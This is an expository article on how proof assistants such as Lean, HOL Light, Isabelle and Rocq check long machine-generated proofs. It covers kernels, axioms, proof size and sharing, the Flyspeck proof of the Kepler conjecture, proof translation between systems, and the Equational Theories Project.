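# Checking machine-generated mathematical proofs against kernel-verified libraries

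## How a kernel and a library check a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check the reasoning. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. The first such systems date from the late 1960s. For decades, people used them mostly on theorems that nobody doubted, along with a few proofs too long or too computational for referees to check by hand. AI systems now write proofs too, and some of these are longer than any person will read. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 2026 runs to 13 million lines.

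The usual proposal for checking a proof that nobody reads is to translate every step into a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks each step against the rules of a logic and a library of definitions and theorems that it has already accepted. How well this works depends on details of the system, which are easiest to see in Lean. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026).

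### From a script to a proof object

The text that a person or an AI system types into Lean differs a good deal from what the kernel checks. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual, a parser turns the characters into syntax trees, macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic syntax, and a program called the elaborator converts the result into a much simpler core language. That language has ten kinds of expression, including variables, names of earlier results, function definitions and function applications. A complete derivation in the core language is called a proof object, or a proof term in Lean.

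People rarely write long proof terms by hand. Instead, they write scripts of tactics, programs that build the term for them. The tactic `constructor`, given the goal "p and q", leaves two smaller goals, p and q, and records how to combine their proofs. The tactic `simp` searches for a chain of simplifications and, if it finds one, produces the term that justifies it. A tactic can be arbitrarily complicated, call a language model or contain bugs without threatening the theorem, because the kernel checks the term it produces. Freer and Subramanian prove "if p and q, then q and p" in three styles, one with an explicit term and two with tactics, and all three give the kernel the same term.

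*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers writing their own kernel, describes an extreme case. Part of `aesop`, a widely used search tactic, relies on a definition that breaks the rules of Lean's logic. Lean allows such definitions if they are marked "unsafe", but bars them from proofs. The proofs that `aesop` finds are ordinary proof terms, so a user can check them without checking `aesop`.

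The official kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. It looks up names, substitutes arguments for variables, computes the type of an expression and decides whether two types are equal.

### One small proof in full

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. Propositions are also types, and the members of a proposition are its proofs, so `hp : p` means "hp is a proof of p". An implication `p → q` is the type of functions that take a proof of p and return a proof of q. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains these conventions at length. Under them, checking a proof means checking that an expression has the type its author claims.

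Take the theorem that if p holds and q holds, then "p and q" holds:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q :=
  And.intro hp hq
```

`Prop` is the type of all propositions. `And.intro` is the rule for proving a conjunction, and *Notes on Lean* prints its full signature: it takes two propositions a and b, a proof of a and a proof of b, and returns a proof of `a ∧ b`. The script supplies only the two proofs, since the elaborator can work out the propositions from them. In the core language nothing stays implicit, and the kernel receives this term (the sign `@` means that every argument appears):

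```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) => @And.intro p q hp hq
```

The kernel first removes the opening `fun` and treats p, q, hp and hq as variables with known types. This leaves `And.intro` applied to four arguments, one at a time. For each application, the kernel computes the types of the function and the argument, checks that the argument's type equals the one the function expects, and substitutes the argument into the rest of the function's type.

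| Expression | Type expected of the new argument | Type found | Type of the whole so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `And.intro` | none | none | `∀ a b : Prop, a → b → a ∧ b` |
| `And.intro p` | `Prop` | `Prop` | `∀ b : Prop, p → b → p ∧ b` |
| `And.intro p q` | `Prop` | `Prop` | `p → q → p ∧ q` |
| `And.intro p q hp` | `p` | `p` | `q → p ∧ q` |
| `And.intro p q hp hq` | `q` | `q` | `p ∧ q` |

The kernel then binds the four variables again and obtains the type `∀ p q : Prop, p → q → p ∧ q`. It compares this type with the statement of the theorem, finds them equal and accepts the proof. If the proof had used `@And.intro p q hq hp`, with hp and hq in the wrong order, the third argument would have been a proof of q where a proof of p was required. Since p and q are different variables and no rule makes them equal, the kernel would have stopped with an error.

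In this example the types being compared match letter for letter, but that isn't always the case. The kernel treats two expressions as equal when computation and the unfolding of definitions reduce them to the same form. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) gives the standard example. For natural numbers, n + 0 = n is true by the definition of addition, while 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. Unfolding can be slow, and the order in which a kernel tries its comparisons greatly affects the running time. Otherwise, a long proof differs from this one mainly in the number of such steps.

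### How a theorem enters a library

Once the kernel has accepted `both`, it adds the theorem to its environment, a table that maps names to definitions and theorems. Before that it also makes some routine checks: the name must be new, and the statement must be a well-formed type with no stray variables. A later proof may then use the theorem by name:

```lean
theorem swapped (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p :=
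  both q p hq hp
```

To check `swapped`, the kernel looks up the type of `both` and makes four comparisons like those in the table. It does not read the proof of `both`, because a proof can refer only to things that have already passed the check. The contents of the old proof also make no difference, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a convention known as proof irrelevance. A later proof therefore needs only the fact that some proof exists. The kernel does unfold definitions, however, and the meaning of every later statement depends on them.

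A proof's dependencies are the earlier definitions, theorems and axioms it uses. Citing one in Lean is stricter than citing it on paper, as Coretto shows with the dominated convergence theorem, which lets an analyst exchange a limit and an integral. A statistics paper invokes the theorem in a phrase, but in Lean the author must supply proofs that each function in the sequence is measurable and that the sequence converges, along with a dominating function and proofs that it is integrable and dominates the sequence. If any of these is missing, the kernel rejects the step unless the author adds the missing condition to the theorem as a visible hypothesis.

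A library can grow without making the kernel larger, and nobody has to trust the people who wrote it as long as the kernel has checked its contents. A library can also lack results that a project needs. Freer and Subramanian describe a formalization of de Finetti's theorem in probability that took over 43,000 lines of Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked the measure theory it depends on.

Lean saves accepted declarations in compiled files and loads them when another file imports them. A sceptical user can replay the stored proofs, which means running them through a kernel again outside the process that produced them. The tool `lean4checker` can replay the whole chain of dependencies or, to save time, only selected files, assuming that the rest are correct.

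### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a declaration with a statement and no proof. The kernel checks only that the statement is well formed, so it will accept a contradiction as an axiom. Lean's *Axioms* declares such an axiom as a warning and derives 2 = 5 in the next line. Lean therefore tracks axioms, and `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through its dependencies. The list for `both` is empty.

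Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. `propext` states that two propositions that imply each other are equal. `Quot.sound` states that two objects related by a chosen relation become equal in the quotient by that relation. For example, the integers can be built as a quotient of pairs of natural numbers, where (a, b) stands for a − b. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, without specifying which, and Lean uses it to derive that every proposition is true or false.

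A fourth name on the list suggests a problem with the proof. Authors who have not finished a proof write `sorry` in the gap. The file then compiles with a warning, and Lean fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any statement. If the proof of `both` had been `sorry`, the proof of `swapped` would still be a correct deduction from `both`, and the editor would still mark it as successful. For `swapped`, only the list of axioms would reveal the gap, because it would include `sorryAx`.

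The Lean tactic `native_decide` settles a computation by running compiled code, which can be 10,000 times faster than the kernel. It adds an axiom to the proof because the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Authors may also declare their own axioms. StatLean, a statistics library that Coretto surveys, has forty-four, most of them standard results stated without proof. A theorem that uses one of these axioms is proved only on the assumption that the axiom is true.

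### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

The separation of an elaborate search from a simple check goes back to two research projects. One was Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began at Eindhoven in 1967. Automath was a language for writing complete mathematical texts, including proofs, in enough detail for a fairly simple program to verify them. Henk Barendregt later named the principle after de Bruijn. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces Adam Chlipala's version, in which a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, even if it uses complicated procedures to find them. A user can then ignore bugs in the search and believe a theorem because the checker has accepted its proof.

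The LCF design comes from Robin Milner. His first system, built at Stanford in 1972 for a logic called the Logic for Computable Functions, kept each proof in memory as it grew, and long proofs filled the memory. Its successor at Edinburgh kept only the theorems. Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language for it, ML, in which "theorem" is a protected data type. A program can create a theorem only by calling one of a few functions that implement the inference rules. A tactic can perform any computation, but it has to call these functions to produce a theorem, so a faulty tactic may fail to produce a theorem but cannot produce a false one. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design.

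Lean and LCF-style systems both require trust in a small amount of code, but they differ in what they keep after checking a proof. Lean keeps a proof term, which anyone can export and give to an independent checker such as nanoda, which implements the kernel's rules in Rust. An LCF-style system carries out every inference but doesn't record the inferences unless someone arranges for it to. Without that record, there is nothing to pass to a second program, and checking the theorem again requires rerunning the scripts.

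### Why the size of a proof object depends on its form

If a system keeps proof objects, their size becomes a practical concern, and it depends heavily on how the system stores them. For example, let t(0) be a single symbol and let t(n+1) = f(t(n), t(n)). Written out as a tree, t(n+1) contains two full copies of t(n) and one new node for f. The number of nodes N(n) therefore satisfies N(0) = 1 and N(n+1) = 2N(n) + 1, which gives N(n) = 2^(n+1) − 1, so t(30) has 2,147,483,647 nodes.

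A program can also store t(n) once and let both arguments of f point to it. Each step then adds a single node, so t(30) has 31. Lean's figures would differ because its applications take one argument at a time, so f(x, y) needs two application nodes. Counting f itself as a node, the same expression has 62 nodes when shared and 4,294,967,293 when written out. This difference matters less than the growth. t(60) has only 61 nodes when shared, but at a billion nodes a second, a program would need about 73 years to walk through it as a tree, compared with about two seconds for t(30).

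*Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore tells implementers never to copy the parts of an expression when they build a larger one, and warns that otherwise checking any nontrivial library will use enormous amounts of memory. The checker must also remember results, because if it recomputes the type of t(29) at each occurrence, it does as much work as if the expression were stored as a full tree. Programs that translate machine-made proofs from one system to another must also preserve sharing, since writing out repeated parts can turn a proof of modest size into one that no kernel can finish checking.

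Lemmas are the most familiar way to avoid repetition, and they can remove repetition that pointers cannot. A lemma such as "for every x, A(x)" is proved once, while the theorems that use it may need A(3), A(17) and A(2^100). Without the lemma, each of these instances needs its own proof. Because these proofs differ, a program cannot store one and point to it in place of the others.

Removing lemmas from a proof can make it much longer. Logicians call the rule that allows a proof to use a lemma the cut rule. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always eliminate cuts from a proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". In 1979, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently constructed families of theorems, one for each n, that have proofs with cuts whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Every proof of these theorems without cuts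 has a length of at least about a tower of n twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), which grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

A version of the construction shows where the length comes from. Suppose that a set contains 0, and that it contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Showing directly that it contains some large number N takes N applications of the second fact. Lemmas allow much bigger jumps. Call a number good at level 0 if it is in the set, and call x good at level k + 1 if adding 2^x to any number good at level k gives a number that is also good at level k. A short argument, which has the same form at every level, proves that 0 is good and that x + 1 is good whenever x is. Because 0 is good at level 6, 1 is good at level 5, 2 at level 4, 4 at level 3, 16 at level 2, 65,536 at level 1 and 2^65,536 at level 0. Six levels of lemmas are enough to reach this number, which has 19,729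 digits, while a proof without them has to apply the second fact 2^65,536 times.

Lean has a direct counterpart to this. When an author introduces an intermediate result h with a proof s and then uses h in an argument t, Lean builds the function "given h, t" and applies it to s. Removing the lemma means carrying out that application, replacing h with s throughout t, and repeating this until no such applications remain.

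Proofs checked against a library therefore need to keep their lemmas. If every proof had to be reduced to the axioms with no intermediate results, some short proofs would become too long for any computer to check. A kernel that can look up earlier theorems by name checks each of their proofs once, and then checks only what a new proof adds. Whoever translates an AI system's proof should also keep the lemmas that the system invented along the way. However, Statman and Orevkov chose their families to make the gap in proof length as wide as possible, and their theorems give no estimate of how much the proof of a typical result in Mathlib would grow without lemmas.

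### Three questions about a checked proof

The kernel checks whether the derivation is valid, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended or whether the formal proof follows the written one.

A successful check shows that a theorem is proved only if everything the check relies on, called the trusted base, is correct. For Lean, this includes the consistency of its logic, the kernel's code, the compiler that translated that code, the machine it runs on, and any axioms the proof uses. How the proof reaches the kernel also matters, because tactics are programs and can do harm when they run. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate trusted file, build the proof in a sandbox, and use a tool called `comparator`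 to replay the exported proof and confirm that it proves that statement.

People still have to judge whether the statement is the right one. Freer and Subramanian point out that Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 where a function has no derivative, so a theorem about derivatives can be formally true at points where a mathematician would say it makes no sense. A person judging a statement has to read it and the definitions it depends on, but can skip the proof.

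A kernel accepts any valid proof of a theorem, so its acceptance doesn't show that a particular written proof is correct. Someone formalizing a written argument may repair it along the way or find a different one, which proves the theorem but leaves the written argument unchecked. Coretto formalized five classical results in statistics and traced each condition in the formal proofs back to the textbooks. Of the 32 mathematical conditions, the textbooks state 22 and leave 9 unstated. The remaining one exposed a gap in a standard proof about maximum likelihood estimates. The proof applies a law of large numbers at a point that varies with the data, but the law it cites covers only points fixed in advance. The theorem is true and the repair is well known, but knowing only that a kernel had accepted the theorem would not reveal the gap.

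The verified proof and the proof that people study can also be separate documents from the start. Coretto reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, in two versions, one verified in Lean and a shorter one without formal verification. The number theorists who examined the proof set the verified version aside and worked on the shorter one.

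## The Kepler conjecture and the cost of replaying every inference

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the face-centred cubic packing, the usual way of stacking oranges. Its density is π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the referees checked many specific assertions, found them essentially correct in every case and were convinced by the general approach. But they could not reliably check every step, and the full proof was published in 2006 without their complete certification.

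Hales had announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. The project, called Flyspeck, grew into an international collaboration that finished its last calculations in 2014 and published its official account in a journal in 2017.

### Four parts in two proof assistants

A packing can be infinite, so the formal statement bounds the number of ball centres in a finite sphere. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres. If the sphere contains n centres, the balls fill about n/r³ of its volume. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18 as r grows.

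The proof reduces this to a question about the neighbours of a single ball. Each neighbour gets a weight that falls steadily from 1, when the centres are 2 apart and the balls touch, to 0, when the centres are 2.52 apart. The central claim is that the weights never add up to more than 12. Any counterexample would produce a plane graph meeting certain restrictions, which Hales calls a tame graph. A computer lists all the tame graphs. For each one, it generates linear inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy and shows that they have no solution. Nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities about lengths, angles and volumes support the rest of the argument.

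| Part | Size | System | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | a book and an 84-page appendix | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle/HOL | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | more than 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The nonlinear inequalities took about 99% of the processor time. The team proved them with interval arithmetic, which computes a range that must contain the value of a function. For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2, one can try subtracting the range of arctan x from the range of x, but the resulting interval, from −0.11 to 1.22, includes negative numbers. Expanding the function around 1.5 and bounding its second derivative gives an interval from 0.108 to 0.927, which proves that the function is positive.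 When an interval is still too wide, the program divides the domain and tries again.

An ordinary numerical program does its arithmetic in the processor's floating-point unit. In Flyspeck, the HOL Light kernel derived every sum and product as a theorem from its rules, down to operations on natural numbers. An informal search first found a good way to divide each domain, so that HOL Light had to carry out only the successful calculation. This still took most of a week on 32 processor cores. A second run at Radboud University took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results, which is better evidence against a hardware fault than against a software bug.

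For the linear programs, an outside solver found multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −0.2974, and HOL Light only had to do the addition. The graph enumeration went through about two billion graphs, too many for a kernel to derive one by one, so Isabelle translated the verified enumeration program into the language ML, ran it and accepted the result as a theorem. Like Lean's `native_decide`, this adds a compiler to the trusted base.

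Hales and colleagues report the processor time used in their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but not its total number of lines or inferences. Yu and Jia (2025), who did not work on the project, put the proof at roughly half a million lines of HOL Light code and hundreds of millions of primitive inferences in *Truth Without Comprehension*. They estimate that one mathematician reading 1,000 inferences an hour would need centuries to finish it.

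The formal proof follows a new written argument, which Hales designed for formalization and revised as that work proceeded. The new argument divides space differently from the original and relies more on computation. The team corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found a bug in the original program for listing graphs, though the 1998 calculation had never triggered it. They say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code, because they formalized the new argument instead.

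### How the parts fit together

No single program run has checked the whole proof. In one HOL Light session, the team proved that the Kepler conjecture follows from the nonlinear inequalities and the list of tame graphs. They then had to prove these two assumptions.

The nonlinear inequalities came from many separate sessions, and HOL Light has no way to pass a theorem from one session to another without rebuilding its proof. The team wrote a modified version that accepts a theorem if another session has already proved it. Because the same words could have different meanings in the two sessions, the program writes out the theorem with every definition, type and axiom behind it, back to the primitive notions of the kernel, and computes an MD5 hash of the text. The second session accepts the theorem only if the hashes match.

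The list of tame graphs came from Isabelle. Importing it automatically would have been difficult because the one existing tool was no longer maintained and HOL Light's kernel does not allow the shortcut through ML. Instead, people translated the statement and all the definitions it depends on into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues call this translation the project's "single greatest vulnerability to error", although it involved no mathematical reasoning. They ask auditors to compare the two versions and inspect the modified HOL Light as well.

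The team also recorded the inferences behind the written argument and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate program for the same logic. Replaying the record in HOL Light took about 40 minutes, while running the original scripts took five hours, most of it spent searching for proofs. The recorded theorem takes all three bodies of calculation as assumptions, so HOL Zero independently checked the written argument but not the 5,000 hours of arithmetic.

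### What a translation has to record

HOL Light follows the LCF design and, to save memory, discards the steps of a proof once the kernel has carried them out. A user who wants to check the proof with another program has to change the kernel to log the steps.

Blanqui (2024), in *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq*, recorded proofs by numbering every theorem. Each of the ten functions that can create a theorem writes a line to disk with the name of the rule and the numbers of the theorems it used. For example, if theorem 41 is s = t and theorem 57 is t = u, the log might record that theorem 58, s = u, follows from 41 and 57 by transitivity. Theorems are numbered in order, so none depends on a later one.

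Logs of this kind are very long because HOL Light's rules mention only equality. Even "p and q" is defined as an equality between two functions, one built from p and q and the other from "true" and "true". Inferring "p and q" from p and q therefore takes several steps in the log instead of one. Renaming a bound variable also takes explicit steps. The log for HOL Light's base library, which has 2,834 named theorems, had 14.3 million steps and took up 5.5 gigabytes. Blanqui then reduced it to 8.5 million steps and 3 gigabytes by logging the most common derived rules, including renaming, as single steps.

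Many of the remaining steps are useless. A tactic may prove several facts and then fail, leaving those facts in the log. Other steps cancel each other out, as when an equation is reversed twice. After Blanqui removed these, 3.4 million steps remained. Of the 182 million steps produced by HOL Light's library of multivariable analysis, about 74 million were useful.

*Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020) describes a much lighter option, an export of HOL Light's library that listed the results each theorem depends on but omitted the proofs. Such a list is useful for searching a library, but a second kernel cannot use it to check anything.

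### Sharing and replay

Steven Obua and Sebastian Skalberg built the first importer that could handle large HOL developments, described in *Importing HOL into Isabelle/HOL* (2006). They found that a proof that fit in memory could be too large for the disk, because writing it out as a tree duplicated the parts that were shared in memory. They therefore saved each shared proof once in its own file and replaced the other copies with links.

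At the time, the base library of HOL Light took up 229 megabytes in 130,000 files, and saving it took about 30 minutes. Hales's proof of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve without crossings divides the plane into an inside and an outside, produced about a million files, too many for simple directory-listing commands to handle.

Their importer reads a theorem, replaces HOL Light's names for types and constants with Isabelle's, and searches Isabelle's library for the resulting statement. If it finds the statement, it uses the existing theorem. Otherwise, it replays the recorded proof through Isabelle's kernel one inference at a time, replaying each shared proof at most once. A mistake in the log or the importer, like a faulty tactic, cannot make Isabelle accept an invalid inference.

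Joe Hurd's OpenTheory project tried to avoid writing a separate translator for every pair of systems. *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* describes a common format in which a proof is a list of instructions for a simple machine. Ten of the machine's instructions carry out primitive inferences, and any member of the HOL family can execute the full set. The first standard library had 450 theorems in 139 packages, a small fraction of what HOL Light contains.

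*Scalable LCF-style proof translation*, by Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss (2013), attributes the slowness of earlier translators to their implementation. After some preprocessing, their tool imported large HOL Light developments into Isabelle faster than HOL Light itself could process them, and it imported Flyspeck, then a year from completion, in a few hours. In an email thread with the same title as the paper, Kumar (2013) called the method "certainly faster than using OpenTheory as it is now". Hurd, by then Leslie-Hurd (2013), replied that before attempting Flyspeck he wanted to make sure his format was not taking up ten times as much space as it needed.

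These results depended on the two systems being similar. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) calls the Kaliszyk–Krauss tool the first efficient and scalable translation of HOL Light proofs, but adds that the foundations of Isabelle/HOL are very close to those of HOL Light. Rocq has a different logic, in which proofs are terms, as they are in Lean. In the latest attempt to overcome that difference, Blanqui and Gontard (*Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, September 2026) translated the whole analysis library, with more than 20,000 theorems, through Dedukti, a language designed to represent proofs from many logics.

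HOL Light took two and a half hours to check the library and record 135 gigabytes of proofs. Translation took another 69 minutes and produced 91 gigabytes of Rocq files. Rocq then needed 21 hours to check them, on a machine with 32 threads and 128 gigabytes of memory. Blanqui's 2024 version could not process the whole library. The new version splits large proofs across files and stores repeated types once for the whole library. A file that uses a lemma now loads only the lemma's statement, so Rocq can check many files in parallel.

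| Library | HOL Light | Rocq | Rocq with Mathcomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 minute 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Analysis | 2 hours 30 minutes, including recording | 21 hours | several days |

The last column gives the times when the theorems also refer to Mathcomp, a large Rocq library. Most of the generated files used to take less than a second to check, but each now spends more than seven seconds loading Mathcomp first. The proofs are too large for most users to install, so the published package contains only definitions, statements, and a script that regenerates and rechecks the proofs.

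A replay also inherits the assumptions of the original system. For example, HOL Light's logic includes the axiom of choice, and translating its proofs into Rocq requires three axioms that are not built into Rocq. These axioms contradicted the logic of early versions of Rocq, and the developers changed that logic in version 8.0, partly to allow them.

### Two copies of the real numbers

Suppose someone exports HOL Light's theory of complex numbers, and everything it depends on, to a related system, HOL4. As Hurd points out, HOL4 then has two versions of the real numbers, its own and the imported one. The imported theorems are correct but apply only to the imported numbers, so a user cannot combine them with HOL4's probability theory, which uses HOL4's own version. Linking the two versions, with proofs that the link is legitimate, is called alignment.

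Flyspeck had a small mismatch between its two definitions of a plane graph. The Isabelle part used a procedure that draws the graph one loop at a time, while the HOL Light part used Euler's formula relating vertices, edges and faces. The team had to prove a connection between the two definitions before combining the parts.

The real numbers are harder because HOL Light and Rocq's standard library construct them differently, and unfolding definitions will not turn one construction into the other. HOL Light starts with nearly additive functions on the natural numbers, which are functions f for which some bound B satisfies |m·f(n) − n·f(m)| ≤ B(m + n) for all m and n. The ratio f(n)/n then approaches a limit, which f represents. For √2, f(n) can be n√2 rounded down, so that f(10) = 14, f(100) = 141 and f(1000) = 1414. HOL Light identifies functions that differ by at most a constant, which gives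 the non-negative reals. It then uses pairs of these to represent differences, which gives the negative numbers.

Blanqui and Gontard connected HOL Light's real numbers to Rocq's using an old theorem, already formally proved in Rocq, that any two Dedekind-complete ordered fields are isomorphic. An ordered field is Dedekind-complete if every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Two ordered fields are isomorphic if some one-to-one correspondence between them preserves addition, multiplication and order. Blanqui and Gontard showed that Rocq's reals and the translated HOL Light reals are both Dedekind-complete ordered fields. They could then define functions between the two types and prove the equations that HOL Light uses to introduce its reals. Everything HOL Light later proves about the real numbers rests on those equations, so Rocq's type can replace HOL Light's in every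 theorem. A one-to-one correspondence alone would not have been enough, because it might not preserve addition.

Each further notion needs its own proof. Blanqui and Gontard wrote tactics for the routine cases, which helped with 71 of 72 recursively defined functions. Their alignments total about 8,000 lines. They wrote about 500 lines on sums, limits and distances to obtain a usable version of one theorem, the ratio test for the convergence of series of vectors. HOL Light uses the Euclidean length of a vector, while Mathcomp's analysis library uses the largest coordinate. The finished theorem is still odd because HOL Light expresses a dimension as a type with that many members and counts an infinite type as dimension 1.

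Systems also differ in how they handle cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In HOL Light every function has a value everywhere, so 1 divided by 0 is some natural number. The OpenTheory library exports a theorem about division only for non-zero divisors, so that no later proof can depend on the arbitrary value. But Hurd had to keep the convention that the predecessor of 0 is 0, because HOL Light and HOL4 use it to define subtraction.

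Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that automatic translation is worth the trouble. In *Porting libraries of mathematics between proof assistants* (2022), he argues that it can at best produce a list of statements certified "as having been proved somewhere, somehow", while users need the actual proofs. He reports that people moved a substantial part of HOL Light's analysis library into Isabelle by hand, which let them extend many results from n-dimensional space to more general settings. His objection is strong for anyone who wants to build on a library. An auditor has less use for readable proofs and can accept a certified list of statements if its terms mean what they appear to mean.

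Someone would have to prove every alignment again for another system, such as Lean, which Blanqui and Gontard name as a possible target. Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is harder still, because HOL Light has no types that depend on values, and removing such types from a proof is an open problem in general. Lean also relies on them, so an auditor cannot simply recheck an arbitrary Lean proof with HOL Light's kernel, which is a few hundred lines of code.

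## Translating theorem provers' derivations into Lean in the Equational Theories Project

An automated theorem prover takes a list of assumptions and a conjecture and searches for a proof. Most of these programs work in first-order logic, which is much simpler than the logic of HOL Light or Lean, so their proofs are easier to translate than those of another proof assistant. Users have a reason to want the translation because the provers are large programs with bugs. In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao launched a project that needed thousands of such proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports its results.

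The project studies magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that takes any two elements and gives an element of the same set. A law is an equation that has to hold for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, if laws that differ only in variable names or the order of the two sides count as one. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The participants set out to settle this for every ordered pair of different laws, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

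No algorithm can decide in every case whether one law implies another. But if one does, a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that some finite chain of rewrites proves it, and automated provers are good at finding such chains. Two participants, Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025), report in *Equational Theories Project* that the last formal proof of a true implication came on the project's ninth day.

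The false implications took longer. Computers found counterexamples for the great majority, but about two dozen needed individual constructions, which people worked out and then formalized. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. More than fifty people had contributed by the time the project reached its goal on 14 April 2025. Counting each law as implying itself, 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false. For finite magmas, one question and its mirror image remain open: whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

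Large language models played a small part. They helped write the project's web tools, completed some lines of Lean and once suggested a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the difficult cases, the publicly available models of the time added nothing to the participants' own ideas.

### One implication by hand

Suppose that x ◇ y = x for all x and y, so that the operation always gives back its left argument. It follows that the operation is associative. In Lean, applying a proof `h` of the law to two elements gives one instance of it, so `h a b` is a proof of a ◇ b = a. Three instances lead from (a ◇ b) ◇ c to a ◇ (b ◇ c):

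| From | To | Substitution in x ◇ y = x | Lean term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a ◇ b) ◇ c | a ◇ b | x is a ◇ b, y is c | `h (a ◇ b) c` |
| a ◇ b | a | x is a, y is b | `h a b` |
| a | a ◇ (b ◇ c) | x is a, y is b ◇ c, used from right to left | `(h a (b ◇ c)).symm` |

In the last row, `.symm` reverses an equation. The complete proof joins the three equations with `.trans`:

```lean
theorem left_assoc (G : Type) [Magma G]
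    (h : ∀ x y : G, x ◇ y = x) (a b c : G) :
    (a ◇ b) ◇ c = a ◇ (b ◇ c) :=
  (h (a ◇ b) c).trans ((h a b).trans (h a (b ◇ c)).symm)
```

Another proof starts by rewriting a ◇ b to a inside (a ◇ b) ◇ c, which gives a ◇ c. Its first term is `congrArg (fun t => t ◇ c) (h a b)`, where the function marks the place of the rewrite. For each rewrite, a translator therefore needs the equation, the substitution, the direction and the place.

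Vampire, the project's most-used prover, works by contradiction. To prove that ◇ is associative, it starts from the assumption that (a ◇ b) ◇ c ≠ a ◇ (b ◇ c) for some a, b and c, and rewrites both sides until it reaches a ≠ a. In Lean, a proof `n` that two things differ is a function that turns any proof of their equality into a contradiction. After the first rewrite, `fun e => n ((h (a ◇ b) c).trans e)` proves that a ◇ b ≠ a ◇ (b ◇ c), because a proof `e` that these are equal would make the original two sides equal. Two more terms of this kind lead to a ≠ a, which is a contradiction.

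### From Vampire's trace to a Lean proof

Vampire prints its proof as a trace, a numbered list of formulas in which each line names a rule and the earlier lines it used. Weber and Tsyrklevich show the trace for a slightly harder implication, from x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ y) = x to x ◇ (x ◇ x) = x. The trace has twelve lines, most of which restate the law or set up the contradiction. The main step is labeled "superposition 8,8", meaning Vampire used the equation in line 8 to rewrite part of another copy of the same equation.

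This works because setting y to ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)) ◇ z gives (x ◇ x) ◇ y the same form as the left side of the law, with x ◇ x in place of x. The law then reduces (x ◇ x) ◇ y to x ◇ x, which leaves x ◇ (x ◇ x) = x.

The trace contains neither this choice of y nor the place of the rewrite. The project's translator, a script outside Lean, reads the trace and writes a file in which the step becomes a line of this form:

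```lean
have eq10 (x : G) : x ◇ (x ◇ x) = x := superpose eq8 eq8
```

When Lean compiles the file, a small program called `superpose` has to fill in the missing details. It compares the new equation with one of the two old ones and tries to use the other to account for any differences. Weber and Tsyrklevich point out that a simple version of this method fails here because it matches y with x at the first opportunity and then gets stuck trying to prove x ◇ x = x. Their version can go back and try another match.

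The variable z is another problem, because it disappears from the result and the trace gives it no value. Any element will do, but Lean allows empty types, so `superpose` has to supply a specific element. It can use one that the proof by contradiction assumed to exist.

Other rules have their own counterparts in Lean. In *Vampire -> Lean*, a discussion thread begun by Bucko (2024), Daniel Weber explains that Vampire's routine simplifications become calls to `simp only`, restricted to the equations named in the trace. He also says the code for preparing formulas was too specific to the project to release as a general tool.

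Some participants avoided proofs by contradiction. Bolan and colleagues describe MagmaEgg, a prover written for the project that outputs a chain of rewrites as a single Lean term, much like the proof of `left_assoc`. MagmaEgg names each repeated subexpression once, which preserves sharing.

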